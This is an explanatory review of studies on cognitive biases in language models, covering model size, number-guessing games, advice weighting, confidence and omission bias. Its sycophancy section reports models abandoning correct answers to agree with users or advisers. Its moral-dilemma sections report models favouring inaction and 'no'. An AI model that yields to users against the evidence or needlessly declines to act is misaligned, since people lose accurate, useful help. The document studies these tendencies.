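Knipper and colleagues ran a much larger test, collecting more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in each scenario 25 different ways, and worded each version at five levels of detail. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the lowest share of biased answers (17.8%), and the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave the highest (57.3%).

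The Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly, because its seven versions range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The share of biased answers fell from 57% in the smallest version to 39% at 7 billion parameters and 31% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. The benefit of size levelled off in other families too, and it varied between biases. On questions about representativeness, such as guessing someone's job from their clothes, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave slightly more biased answers than the smallest. Knipper and colleagues' summary figure for the effect of size, 39.5%, is harder to interpret than the Qwen2.5 results, because they describe it in their abstract as the share of cases in which larger models reduce bias and in their conclusion as the largest reduction.

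More detailed prompts reduced the average share of biased answers slightly, from 39% with the shortest prompts to 34.5% with the longest. Biased answers fell most for the availability heuristic, from 28% to 13%. Some of the longer prompts explicitly asked for objective, accurate or fair answers, so that request may have mattered more than the detail. The exception was overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character instead of their situation. For example, an interviewer might reject an irritable candidate without asking whether something is wrong. These biased answers rose from 33% with the shortest prompts to 48% at the third level of detail, a larger increase than the 8.8% given in the paper's abstract.

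Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors, gave them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. The models' share of rational answers to three questions about risk was 29 percentage points lower than when they were only told to be rational. Describing a bias to a model may lead it to reproduce that bias, even if the prompt also warns against it.

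Knipper and colleagues count every answer except the typical human error as resistance, which makes their trends hard to interpret for both the weakest and the most capable models. By this measure, the confused early models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested would have been more than 95% resistant. Confused answers may also be why the smallest Llama 3.2 model appears about as resistant to anchoring as Llama 3.1 70B, with scores of 64% and 66%. Random guessing can instead make a model look more biased than it is, since a model that guesses among three options will pick the biased one a third of the time. Among capable models, a fall in biased answers could mean that a bias has faded or that it has reversed.

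### Guessing what other people will guess

In a game that economists call a beauty contest, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice would be about 33. Players who expect others to work this out should choose 22, those who expect others to choose 22 should choose about 15, and so on down to zero. Perfectly rational players who know that everyone else is rational all choose zero. Real people rarely do, so a good player has to judge how many steps of this reasoning the others will follow.

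Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the game from earlier human experiments, 50 times each. In two versions, the opponents were undergraduates, as in an experiment that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, and the models chose lower numbers than Nagel's students had. An HSE University press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, says the models play "too smart" and lose because they expect people to be more logical than they are. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, a news report on the study, takes the low numbers as a sign that models reason through more steps than people do.

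But a low number isn't necessarily a mistake. The students averaged 36.73 when the target was two-thirds of the average, so the winning number was about 24, well below their average. The brackets in the table show what the other players would have to average for a model's choice to be right. This figure is the model's choice divided by the target fraction, ignoring the small effect of the model's own number on the average.

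| Player | Target: half the average | Target: two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.05 | 36.73 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 (41) | 22.01 (33) |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 (39) | 22.24 (33) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 (25) | 16.22 (24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 (18) | 14.86 (22) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 (4) | 2.80 (4) |

In the two-thirds game, every model chose as if the students would pick lower numbers than they did, though the two GPT models were close. In the other game, Claude was nearly right and the GPT models underestimated the students' rationality. Llama greatly overestimated it in both games. The models often, but not always, overestimated people's rationality. Alekseenko and colleagues didn't have the models play against anyone, so they didn't observe any model losing.

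The instructions further complicate the comparison because they told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and education. A model that took this literally would try to choose as a student would, so its choices should average about 37. By that standard, all five models did badly in the two-thirds game, including those whose choices would have come close to winning.

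Larger Llama models chose much lower numbers in the two-thirds game. The model with 1 billion parameters averaged 53, the one with 70 billion averaged 34, and the one with 405 billion averaged 18. The smallest model did no better than random guessing, while the largest went well below the human average. Older chatbots fit this pattern. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in a three-player version. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* also reports agents that reasoned through at most one step, fewer than people do.

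The models may have recognised this famous game and recalled its theoretical answer, zero. Alekseenko and colleagues tested this by recasting the game as a television show in which contestants put stones in a pot. The overall pattern held, and Llama chose exactly zero every time in 10 of the 16 versions. The models therefore weren't relying on the usual wording, but they may still have recognised the rules, which stayed the same.

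The game has a simpler solution when there are only two players, because the lower number always wins. If the numbers are a and b, two-thirds of their average is (a + b)/3, which is below the midpoint between them and therefore closer to the smaller one, so zero can't lose. None of the five models' explanations included this argument, and their average choices against first-year students ranged from 19 to 26. People find the two-player game difficult too. In the original experiment, 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose zero. A model can thus appear more rational than people when playing in a large group and still miss the solution to the easier two-player game.

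### The same bias in three languages

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, Hebrew and Russian, and compared them with 169 people who each answered in one of those languages.

One task was a version of the card-selection test that psychologists use to study confirmation bias. An airline agent has to enforce the rule that anyone flying abroad from New York must show a passport. Of four passengers, one is flying to London, one is flying to Boston, one shows a passport and one shows an identity card. The agent needs to check the passenger going to London and the one with the identity card, because only they could be breaking the rule. Many people also check the passenger with the passport, which can confirm the rule but can't reveal a violation.

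In English, 19% of people chose correctly, while GPT-4o was right about 84% of the time, Claude over 90% and Gemini always. The models did about as well in Hebrew. In Russian, Claude and Gemini were always right, but GPT-4o was right only 45% of the time, slightly below the 49% for people.

The other tasks tested the availability heuristic through judgments of word frequency. Grander and colleagues say the models did well on logic but made human-like errors on these judgments. Their figures support this mainly for one question in English, which asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. "No" is much more common, but GPT-4o said so in only 2 of 58 answers and Claude in 11. Gemini was right 34% of the time and people 28%. In Hebrew, where "no" is also more common, all three models beat people, and Claude was always right, so a general preference for the word "yes" is unlikely to explain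 the English result.

The models also beat people on Kahneman and Tversky's original question, whether the letter R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people say first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but R is more often third. People were right 24% of the time, GPT-4o 59%, Claude 72% and Gemini 95%. The researchers had told the models not to use knowledge of well-known tests, but we can't tell from this whether the models had already learned the answer. The two word questions supposedly measure the same bias, yet GPT-4o did much worse than people on one and much better on the other. A trend based on one question per bias could easily depend on which question the researchers chose.

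### What newer models add

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue instead that biases intensify with each generation of models. They mostly cite studies of social bias, such as harsher judgments of people who write in African American English or inferences about character from a face. In their account, newer models have learned to give the unbiased answer when asked directly, but indirect tests still reveal the bias. This is compatible with the progress on logic puzzles and probability, because developers can check the answers to those problems, while a prejudice that only appears indirectly is harder to notice and correct.

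The newest evidence on the classic decision biases comes from Kraishan's tests of models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both released in late 2025. These models still showed anchoring, so at least one human bias persists in models far more capable than those that solved the bat problem. If the direction of his scores is confirmed, his framing result would be the best evidence that a bias can flip as models improve.

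None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026, and none tracks a single bias across several model generations as it changes from the human direction to the opposite one. That would require testing successive models on the same items, including older models, which companies often withdraw. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to keep older models available for this kind of comparison.

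## Do models give too much weight to disagreement?

People usually give other people's opinions too little weight. In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 37% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when they had no particular reason to trust or distrust it, and 48% of the way when they had reason to think it was good. The best answer is usually halfway between the two estimates if both people are equally reliable, and closer to the adviser's if the adviser is more reliable.

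Language models can give too much weight to disagreement, whereas people tend to give it too little. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that several models abandoned their answers far too readily after opposing advice. The same models became too confident in an answer, and more reluctant to change it, when they could see that they had given it. This second effect resembles the human tendency. Both effects operate in an ordinary conversation, and which is stronger depends on the model.

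### Hiding a model's first answer

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. After the model answered, a second message gave another language model's answer and that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers invented this adviser. Its answer agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx" as a neutral case. The researchers also either left the model's own first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". This gave 36 conditions, and the model answered every question once in each.

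Psychologists can't hide people's first answers from them in this way, because they have to ask for those answers, and people then remember what they said and how sure they felt. Gemma's only record of the exchange is the text it receives, so deleting the answer from that text removes it completely. The researchers also calculated Gemma's confidence without asking for it, using the probabilities the model gave to the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy as closely as possible.

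The table shows how often the model's final answer differed from its first, and the gap between its final confidence in its first answer and an ideal reasoner's. A positive gap means the model was too confident in its first answer, and a gap of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Gap from ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | About 12% | +0.001 |
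| Agrees | Hidden | Almost never | +0.051 |
| Opposes | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.300 |
| Neutral | Shown | Never | +0.210 |
| Agrees | Shown | Never | +0.090 |
| Opposes | Shown | 39.2% | +0.086 |

The 12% is calculated from the 32.5% average that Kumaran and colleagues report for the three hidden conditions. It reflects randomness in the model's answers, because nothing in that condition gave the model a reason to change. The model's confidence was almost exactly right in that condition, so a second message without advice didn't distort its confidence.

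### What an ideal reasoner would do

The ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Suppose a model is 70% confident, so its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. An adviser who is right 75% of the time is right three times as often as wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by three and disagreement divides them by three:

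- If the adviser agrees, the odds become 7, which is a probability of 87.5%.
- If the adviser disagrees, the odds become 0.78, which is a probability of about 43.8%.

The ideal reasoner's confidence rises by 17.5 percentage points when the adviser agrees and falls by 26.2 when the adviser disagrees. The adviser is equally reliable in both cases, so the ideal reasoner gives agreement and disagreement the same weight. The shifts differ because a probability of 70% has less room to rise than to fall. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), both shifts have a size of about 1.1.

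On a probability scale, a larger response to opposing advice is therefore no sign of bias. The version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless describes stronger updating after opposing advice than after supporting advice as a departure from Bayesian reasoning. Some of the evidence for this depends on the scale. In one analysis of the hidden conditions, opposing advice had a weight of −0.41 on the change in confidence and supporting advice +0.17. An ideal reasoner would show a similar imbalance. If it started at 75% confidence, it would lose an average of 31 percentage points after opposing advice and gain an average of 14 after supporting advice, across the six levels of adviser accuracy.

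A second analysis removes this problem by dividing the model's change in confidence by the ideal change. When the first answer was hidden, the average ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. A smaller problem remains, because the ratio for supporting advice can't rise very far. In the example above, confidence can rise by at most 30 points, which is 1.7 times the ideal, but it can fall by up to 2.7 times the ideal. A reasoner in that example that gave all advice twice its proper weight in log-odds would have ratios of 1.5 for supporting advice and 1.9 for opposing advice.

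The model probably still overweights disagreement more than agreement when changes in confidence are measured in log-odds instead of probabilities. If every question had started at 70% confidence with a 75% accurate adviser, the published ratios would mean that the model gave agreement slightly more than its proper weight in log-odds and disagreement about four times its proper weight. With a starting confidence of 90%, disagreement would get only about twice its proper weight. These conversions are rough because the ratios are averages over many questions and levels of accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues plot the changes in log-odds but base their tests on probabilities.

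The choice of scale has affected other results too. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models revised their estimates more after evidence that a patient was getting worse than after matched evidence of improvement. In percentage points, this held for weak, moderate and strong evidence. When the researchers divided each change by how far the estimate could still move in that direction, it held for moderate and strong evidence but reversed slightly for weak evidence. Studies of people have the same difficulty. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a 2017 study of beliefs about a US presidential election, many participants were already certain who would win, so news that supported their belief couldn't make them more confident. The researchers note that this may explain why opposing news appeared to have more influence.

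### Evidence that doesn't depend on the scale

In a choice between two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so the ideal change in confidence is zero on any scale. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden and such an adviser disagreed with it, Gemma switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

The same comparison can be made for more accurate advisers. An ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so if it is more than 60% confident, it should keep its answer when a 60% accurate adviser disagrees. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

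| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma therefore gave opposing advice too much weight, whichever scale is used. The table doesn't establish that the model was especially sensitive to disagreement, because it has no data on agreement. The model also received only a question and a recommendation in these conditions, so it couldn't detect that the advice opposed its first answer. The recommendation conflicted only with the answer the model would probably have given without help.

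A simpler explanation is that models discount their own view whenever someone else offers an answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this with arithmetic problems. They measured, in log-odds, how strongly each model favoured a proposed answer over the correct one before and after seeing the proposal. An ideal reasoner would carry over its initial preference in full, with a weight of 1, but the nine models they tested gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

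Discounting of this kind could produce much of Gemma's asymmetry. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer, halves the log-odds of that answer, and treats a 75% accurate adviser as if it were 83% accurate. Its confidence in the answer rises to 88% after agreement, almost exactly the ideal, and falls to 23% after disagreement, far below the ideal of 44%. The model gave both pieces of advice the same weight, but only its response to disagreement looks wrong. This is because underweighting its own answer and overweighting the advice cancel out after agreement but add up after disagreement.

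The existing data could help separate the two explanations. When the model starts near 50% confidence, it has almost no initial preference to discount, so agreement and disagreement should move it equally far. If disagreement still moved it further, the model would be treating opposing advice differently. Kawada and Kellis didn't test Gemma 3, but the two Gemma 4 models they tested also had weights below 1.

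### Attachment to its own answer

When Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed that answer after neutral or supporting advice. After opposing advice, it changed its answer only 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although doing so gave the model no new information about the city.

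Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. In people, the term means giving an option more credit after choosing it, for example by remembering the good features of the flat one rented and the bad features of the one turned down. Kumaran and colleagues also cite a visual experiment that found a related effect. People decided which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards the decision they had just made.

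Several control experiments narrow down the cause. The model might have just copied the answer in front of it, so the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number from two, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still considering the question. To test whether models trust text in the conversation more than facts they learned in training, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant facts were in the conversation too. The bias remained. Answers changed in 17% of cases when the first answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden.

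In the third and most informative control, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The change rate was 33% with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. The prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer easier to dismiss. Even so, the result suggests that whether the tested model appears to have written an answer matters more than whether the answer is visible.

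*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found the same kind of bias in models that evaluated options they had chosen. The bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, grew when the model appeared to control the choice, and may be weaker in larger models.

Other models in Kumaran and colleagues' study combined the two effects in different proportions. The table shows their responses to opposing advice.

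| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Gap from ideal, hidden | Gap from ideal, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.312 | −0.250 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not available | Not available |

When the models couldn't see their first answer, confidence fell about 30 points too far in every model with a confidence score. When they could see it, as in a normal conversation, the smaller Gemma remained slightly too confident in that answer, the larger one was close to ideal, and GPT-4o's confidence still fell 25 points too far. The gap can't be calculated for o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so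 the researchers concluded that it couldn't follow the advice at all.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma 3 12B overweighted opposition by a factor of two in the shown condition too. They calculated this by subtracting the confidence boost from seeing the answer. This works only if the boost is as large after opposing advice as after neutral advice, which is doubtful because confidence has a maximum. The combined effect matters more to someone using the model, and it was slight overconfidence in this model.

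### The same answer from the model and from the user

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested models' attachment to an answer without giving them any advice. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, placed an answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so the answers attributed to the model included ones it would not have chosen.

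All six open models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage the model stated, and a label from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. The table gives the difference in confidence in percentage points. They also tested GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI.

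| Measure of confidence | Average of six models | Lowest and highest | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Verbal label | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the difference as up to 26%, but this is the average for the verbal labels, and some individual models showed much larger differences. Three other tests, including school mathematics problems, showed a smaller average effect in the same direction.

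Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good grounds for that answer. That would be reasonable if the model had produced the answer, but the researchers had inserted it. The models were also too confident in the user's answers. Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 135% and 243% for the user's answers and between 198% and 315% for those attributed to the model.

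A difference in wording may explain part of the gap. At least one prompt called the model's answer "your answer" but the user's "the answer". The user's version also presented the question and answer together, more like an exam sheet than an opinion. Still, when a model has to judge its own answer, the researchers suggest presenting that answer as part of the user's message, which gives a more accurate estimate.

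### What does stated confidence measure?

The gap was largest for verbal labels, and a later experiment suggests why. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The models hadn't known about this second decision when they stated their confidence.

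Kumaran compared how well a model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct and whether it stood by that answer. He used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the outcome being predicted has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen answer without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting whether the model stood by its answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options predicted both about equally well.

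If a model based its decision on its stated confidence, some gap would appear even if that confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that didn't use reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In these models, stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by the answer that is separate from the estimate of correctness.

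Kumaran found signs of this readiness inside Gemma 4 31B immediately after the model answered. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. Shifting this activity towards the pattern for low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers, so the pattern had some influence on the decision.

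This finding doesn't undermine the 2025 advice study's comparison with the ideal reasoner, because that study used option probabilities, the measure more closely tied to correctness. But it complicates the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. When a model gives its own answer a "very high" label, the label may partly reflect how likely the model is to keep that answer. This can't easily explain the whole gap, though, because the gap also appeared when they used the probability of "true" instead of labels.

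### Reversed confirmation bias or sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, or seems to believe, at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to accept a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential to advice in the same way.

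They also argue that sycophancy can't explain everything, because a sycophantic model shouldn't cling to its own answer and should overreact equally to agreement and disagreement. The first point is sound, but it only shows that another effect is present. The second is weaker, because an overreaction to agreement could be hidden if the model has little room to move up the scale or if it discounts its own view.

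A more direct objection is that the advice came from another model, and the user only reported it. To separate the user's influence from that of the opinion itself, *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model's log-odds move when a third party holds an opinion and how much further they move when the user holds it. Only the extra movement is clearly due to the user. Kumaran and colleagues had no condition in which the user held the opinion.

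Kawada and Kellis's results suggest that apparent expertise matters more than pleasing the user. All nine models accepted wrong arithmetic answers more often from a software tool than from a user. They also accepted more when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe". An adviser whose stated accuracy is 70% is more like the calculator than the personal opinion. In separate tests on logic problems, models almost always adopted wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them, so failing to notice the mistake doesn't always explain their deference.

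Whether this is a reversed confirmation bias depends on the condition. When its first answer is hidden, a model has no visible position to defend. No person can be in that situation, so the condition with the answer shown is the one to compare with people. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly close human parallel. In that study, 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. They gave their own judgments too much weight compared with an ideal reasoner, even when the researchers told them their own accuracy and the adviser's. In *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, a 2021 memory experiment, disagreement from a partner lowered people's confidence less than agreement raised it.

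By this comparison, GPT-4o reversed the human tendency, Gemma 3 12B showed it slightly and Gemma 3 27B was close to ideal. Calling GPT-4o's result a reversed confirmation bias is reasonable if the term covers any excessive response to opposing information. But the experiment tested trust in an adviser's verdict, whereas Kraishan used confirmation-bias vignettes in which a model judges arguments. A model could defer too much to an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% and still dismiss a good argument against its view.

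The same behaviour would count as sycophancy under a broad definition. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy about facts as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies, and GPT-4o made the same error with a different source. The paper also reports that reducing sycophancy makes models generally less responsive to information in a conversation. That might bring GPT-4o closer to the ideal, but it would probably make Gemma 3 12B worse, because that model already sticks to its visible answers slightly too firmly.

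## Where do models exaggerate a human bias?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Some parents, for example, refuse a vaccine because it could hurt their child, even when the disease is more likely to hurt them. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how people and four language models answered the same moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. Other researchers report exaggerated biases in how models solve problems, judge faces and rate a politician they have just written about. These reports are harder to assess because some common measures make a model's bias look larger when its answers vary less than people's.

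Some people do not consider a preference for inaction an error. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who accepts this could consistently refuse to act in many dilemmas. The experiments can test whether models prefer inaction more strongly than people do, without settling whether that preference is an error.

### Reluctant to act, but more altruistic

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work or allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's, such as whether to save water during a drought.

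In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the research, reports that this happened whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so a strict attachment to moral rules can't explain the difference. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people and more often recommended donating money or helping a competitor. Both require action, so the models weren't reluctant to act in every situation.

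The second study compared the models with 474 new participants on reworded versions of the dilemmas. The preference for inaction remained, and most of the models also favoured the answer "no", whichever option it stood for. The third study, with 491 people, found both tendencies in everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. A fourth study suggests that the tendencies come from fine-tuning.

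### One dilemma in four versions

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone on an important call must decide whether to leave it to help a roommate with a serious problem. Answering "no" could mean that they care more about the call, that they prefer not to act, or that they tend to say "no". Four versions of the dilemma are enough to separate these explanations. The first three are from 404 Media, and the fourth is added here to complete the set.

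| Situation | Question | Wants to help | Prefers not to act | Prefers to say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you stay with her? | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a model helps in 30%, 70%, 100% and 95% of its answers to the four versions, in that order. In the first two versions, helping means acting, and the model helps 50% of the time on average. In the last two, helping means not acting, and the average is 97.5%. The gap of 47.5 percentage points measures the model's preference for inaction.

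The same four numbers also give the model's preference for "no". The model helps 85% of the time on average when "no" means helping (the second and third versions) and 62.5% when "yes" means helping (the first and fourth), a gap of 22.5 points. Each measure averages over the other preference, so a model that always said "no" would show no preference for inaction.

404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. In the everyday dilemmas, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

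Reluctance to act can't produce this pattern alone, because a model with no other preference would rarely have helped when helping meant acting. A model that was also altruistic would help almost every time when helping meant not acting, and about half the time when it meant acting, if the two tendencies were equally strong. If so, the models matched people in the second case only because the two tendencies cancelled out.

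"Exaggerated" is also a slightly awkward label for these figures, because on some of these items people showed little bias to exaggerate. Psychologists have documented omission bias in people since at least the early 1990s, and the models moved in the direction that earlier research would predict. But the people in this comparison showed almost none, and Dolan reports that people didn't show it in the everyday dilemmas either.

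### A larger test

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, object that Cheung and colleagues tested few families of models and used only 13 paired dilemmas, taken from earlier research on people without an explicit selection method. The dilemmas, they add, cover only the conflict between utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The count of 13 leaves out the everyday dilemmas, but a wider range of models and moral conflicts was worth testing.

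Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection as pairs. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the action version, a friend is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend put the deer down. In the omission version, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them.

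Answers that consistently favor putting the deer down should be "yes" and then "no", while answers that favor letting it live should be "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model rejects action both times even though inaction leads to opposite outcomes. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

To find difficult dilemmas, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each pair from the standpoint of five schools of moral philosophy. They kept the 218 pairs in which one school consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The table shows the results for all 13 models. The last column is omission bias minus action bias, which is how much more often a model chooses an outcome when it doesn't have to act to bring it about.

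| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | +44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | +25 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | +23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | +20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | +17 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15 |
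| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16 |

Ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction. The differences for GPT-4o and Grok are small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed the bias. It acted in both versions of 47 dilemmas and declined to act in both versions of only 13. In the three families with two sizes, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the larger model showed less omission bias.

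GPT-4o's result is the most surprising, because Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in four models, including GPT-4o. The same calculation on their figures gives an average of about +49 points for those four models, compared with −3 for GPT-4o here. The two studies used different dilemmas and prompts, and the model may have changed between them. A model's omission bias on one set of dilemmas evidently predicts its bias on another poorly.

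The rates in the table also overstate how often the bias appears in moral dilemmas generally. The eight models in the main test showed omission bias in about 30% of the selected dilemmas, but in only about 17% of a random sample from the full collection. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that their selection method works. A mild preference for inaction would plausibly matter most when a model has no strong view about the outcome.

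A bigger problem is that "no" always means inaction in this test. The two versions of the deer dilemma correspond to the first and third versions of the roommate dilemma, so a model that says "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues had already found that most of their models favoured "no", so the scores probably reflect both a tendency to say "no" and a preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues also didn't test any people. Their results show that the preference for inaction varies greatly between models, but can't establish that it is stronger than in humans.

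They also tried four ways of reducing the bias. One was asking the eight models to think step by step, which lowered the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14% but raised action bias from 6% to 14%. The models' average preference for inaction almost disappeared, but the share of consistent answers rose only from 64% to 72%. The bias reversed in Gemma 3 12B, where omission bias fell from 55% to 10% and action bias rose from 1% to 23%.

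Stating a moral principle before answering also reduced omission bias on average, although it raised the bias in Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%. Two other methods raised the average: to 40% when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with a tentative answer may use the rest of its reasoning to justify it.

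### Adding when it would be better to remove

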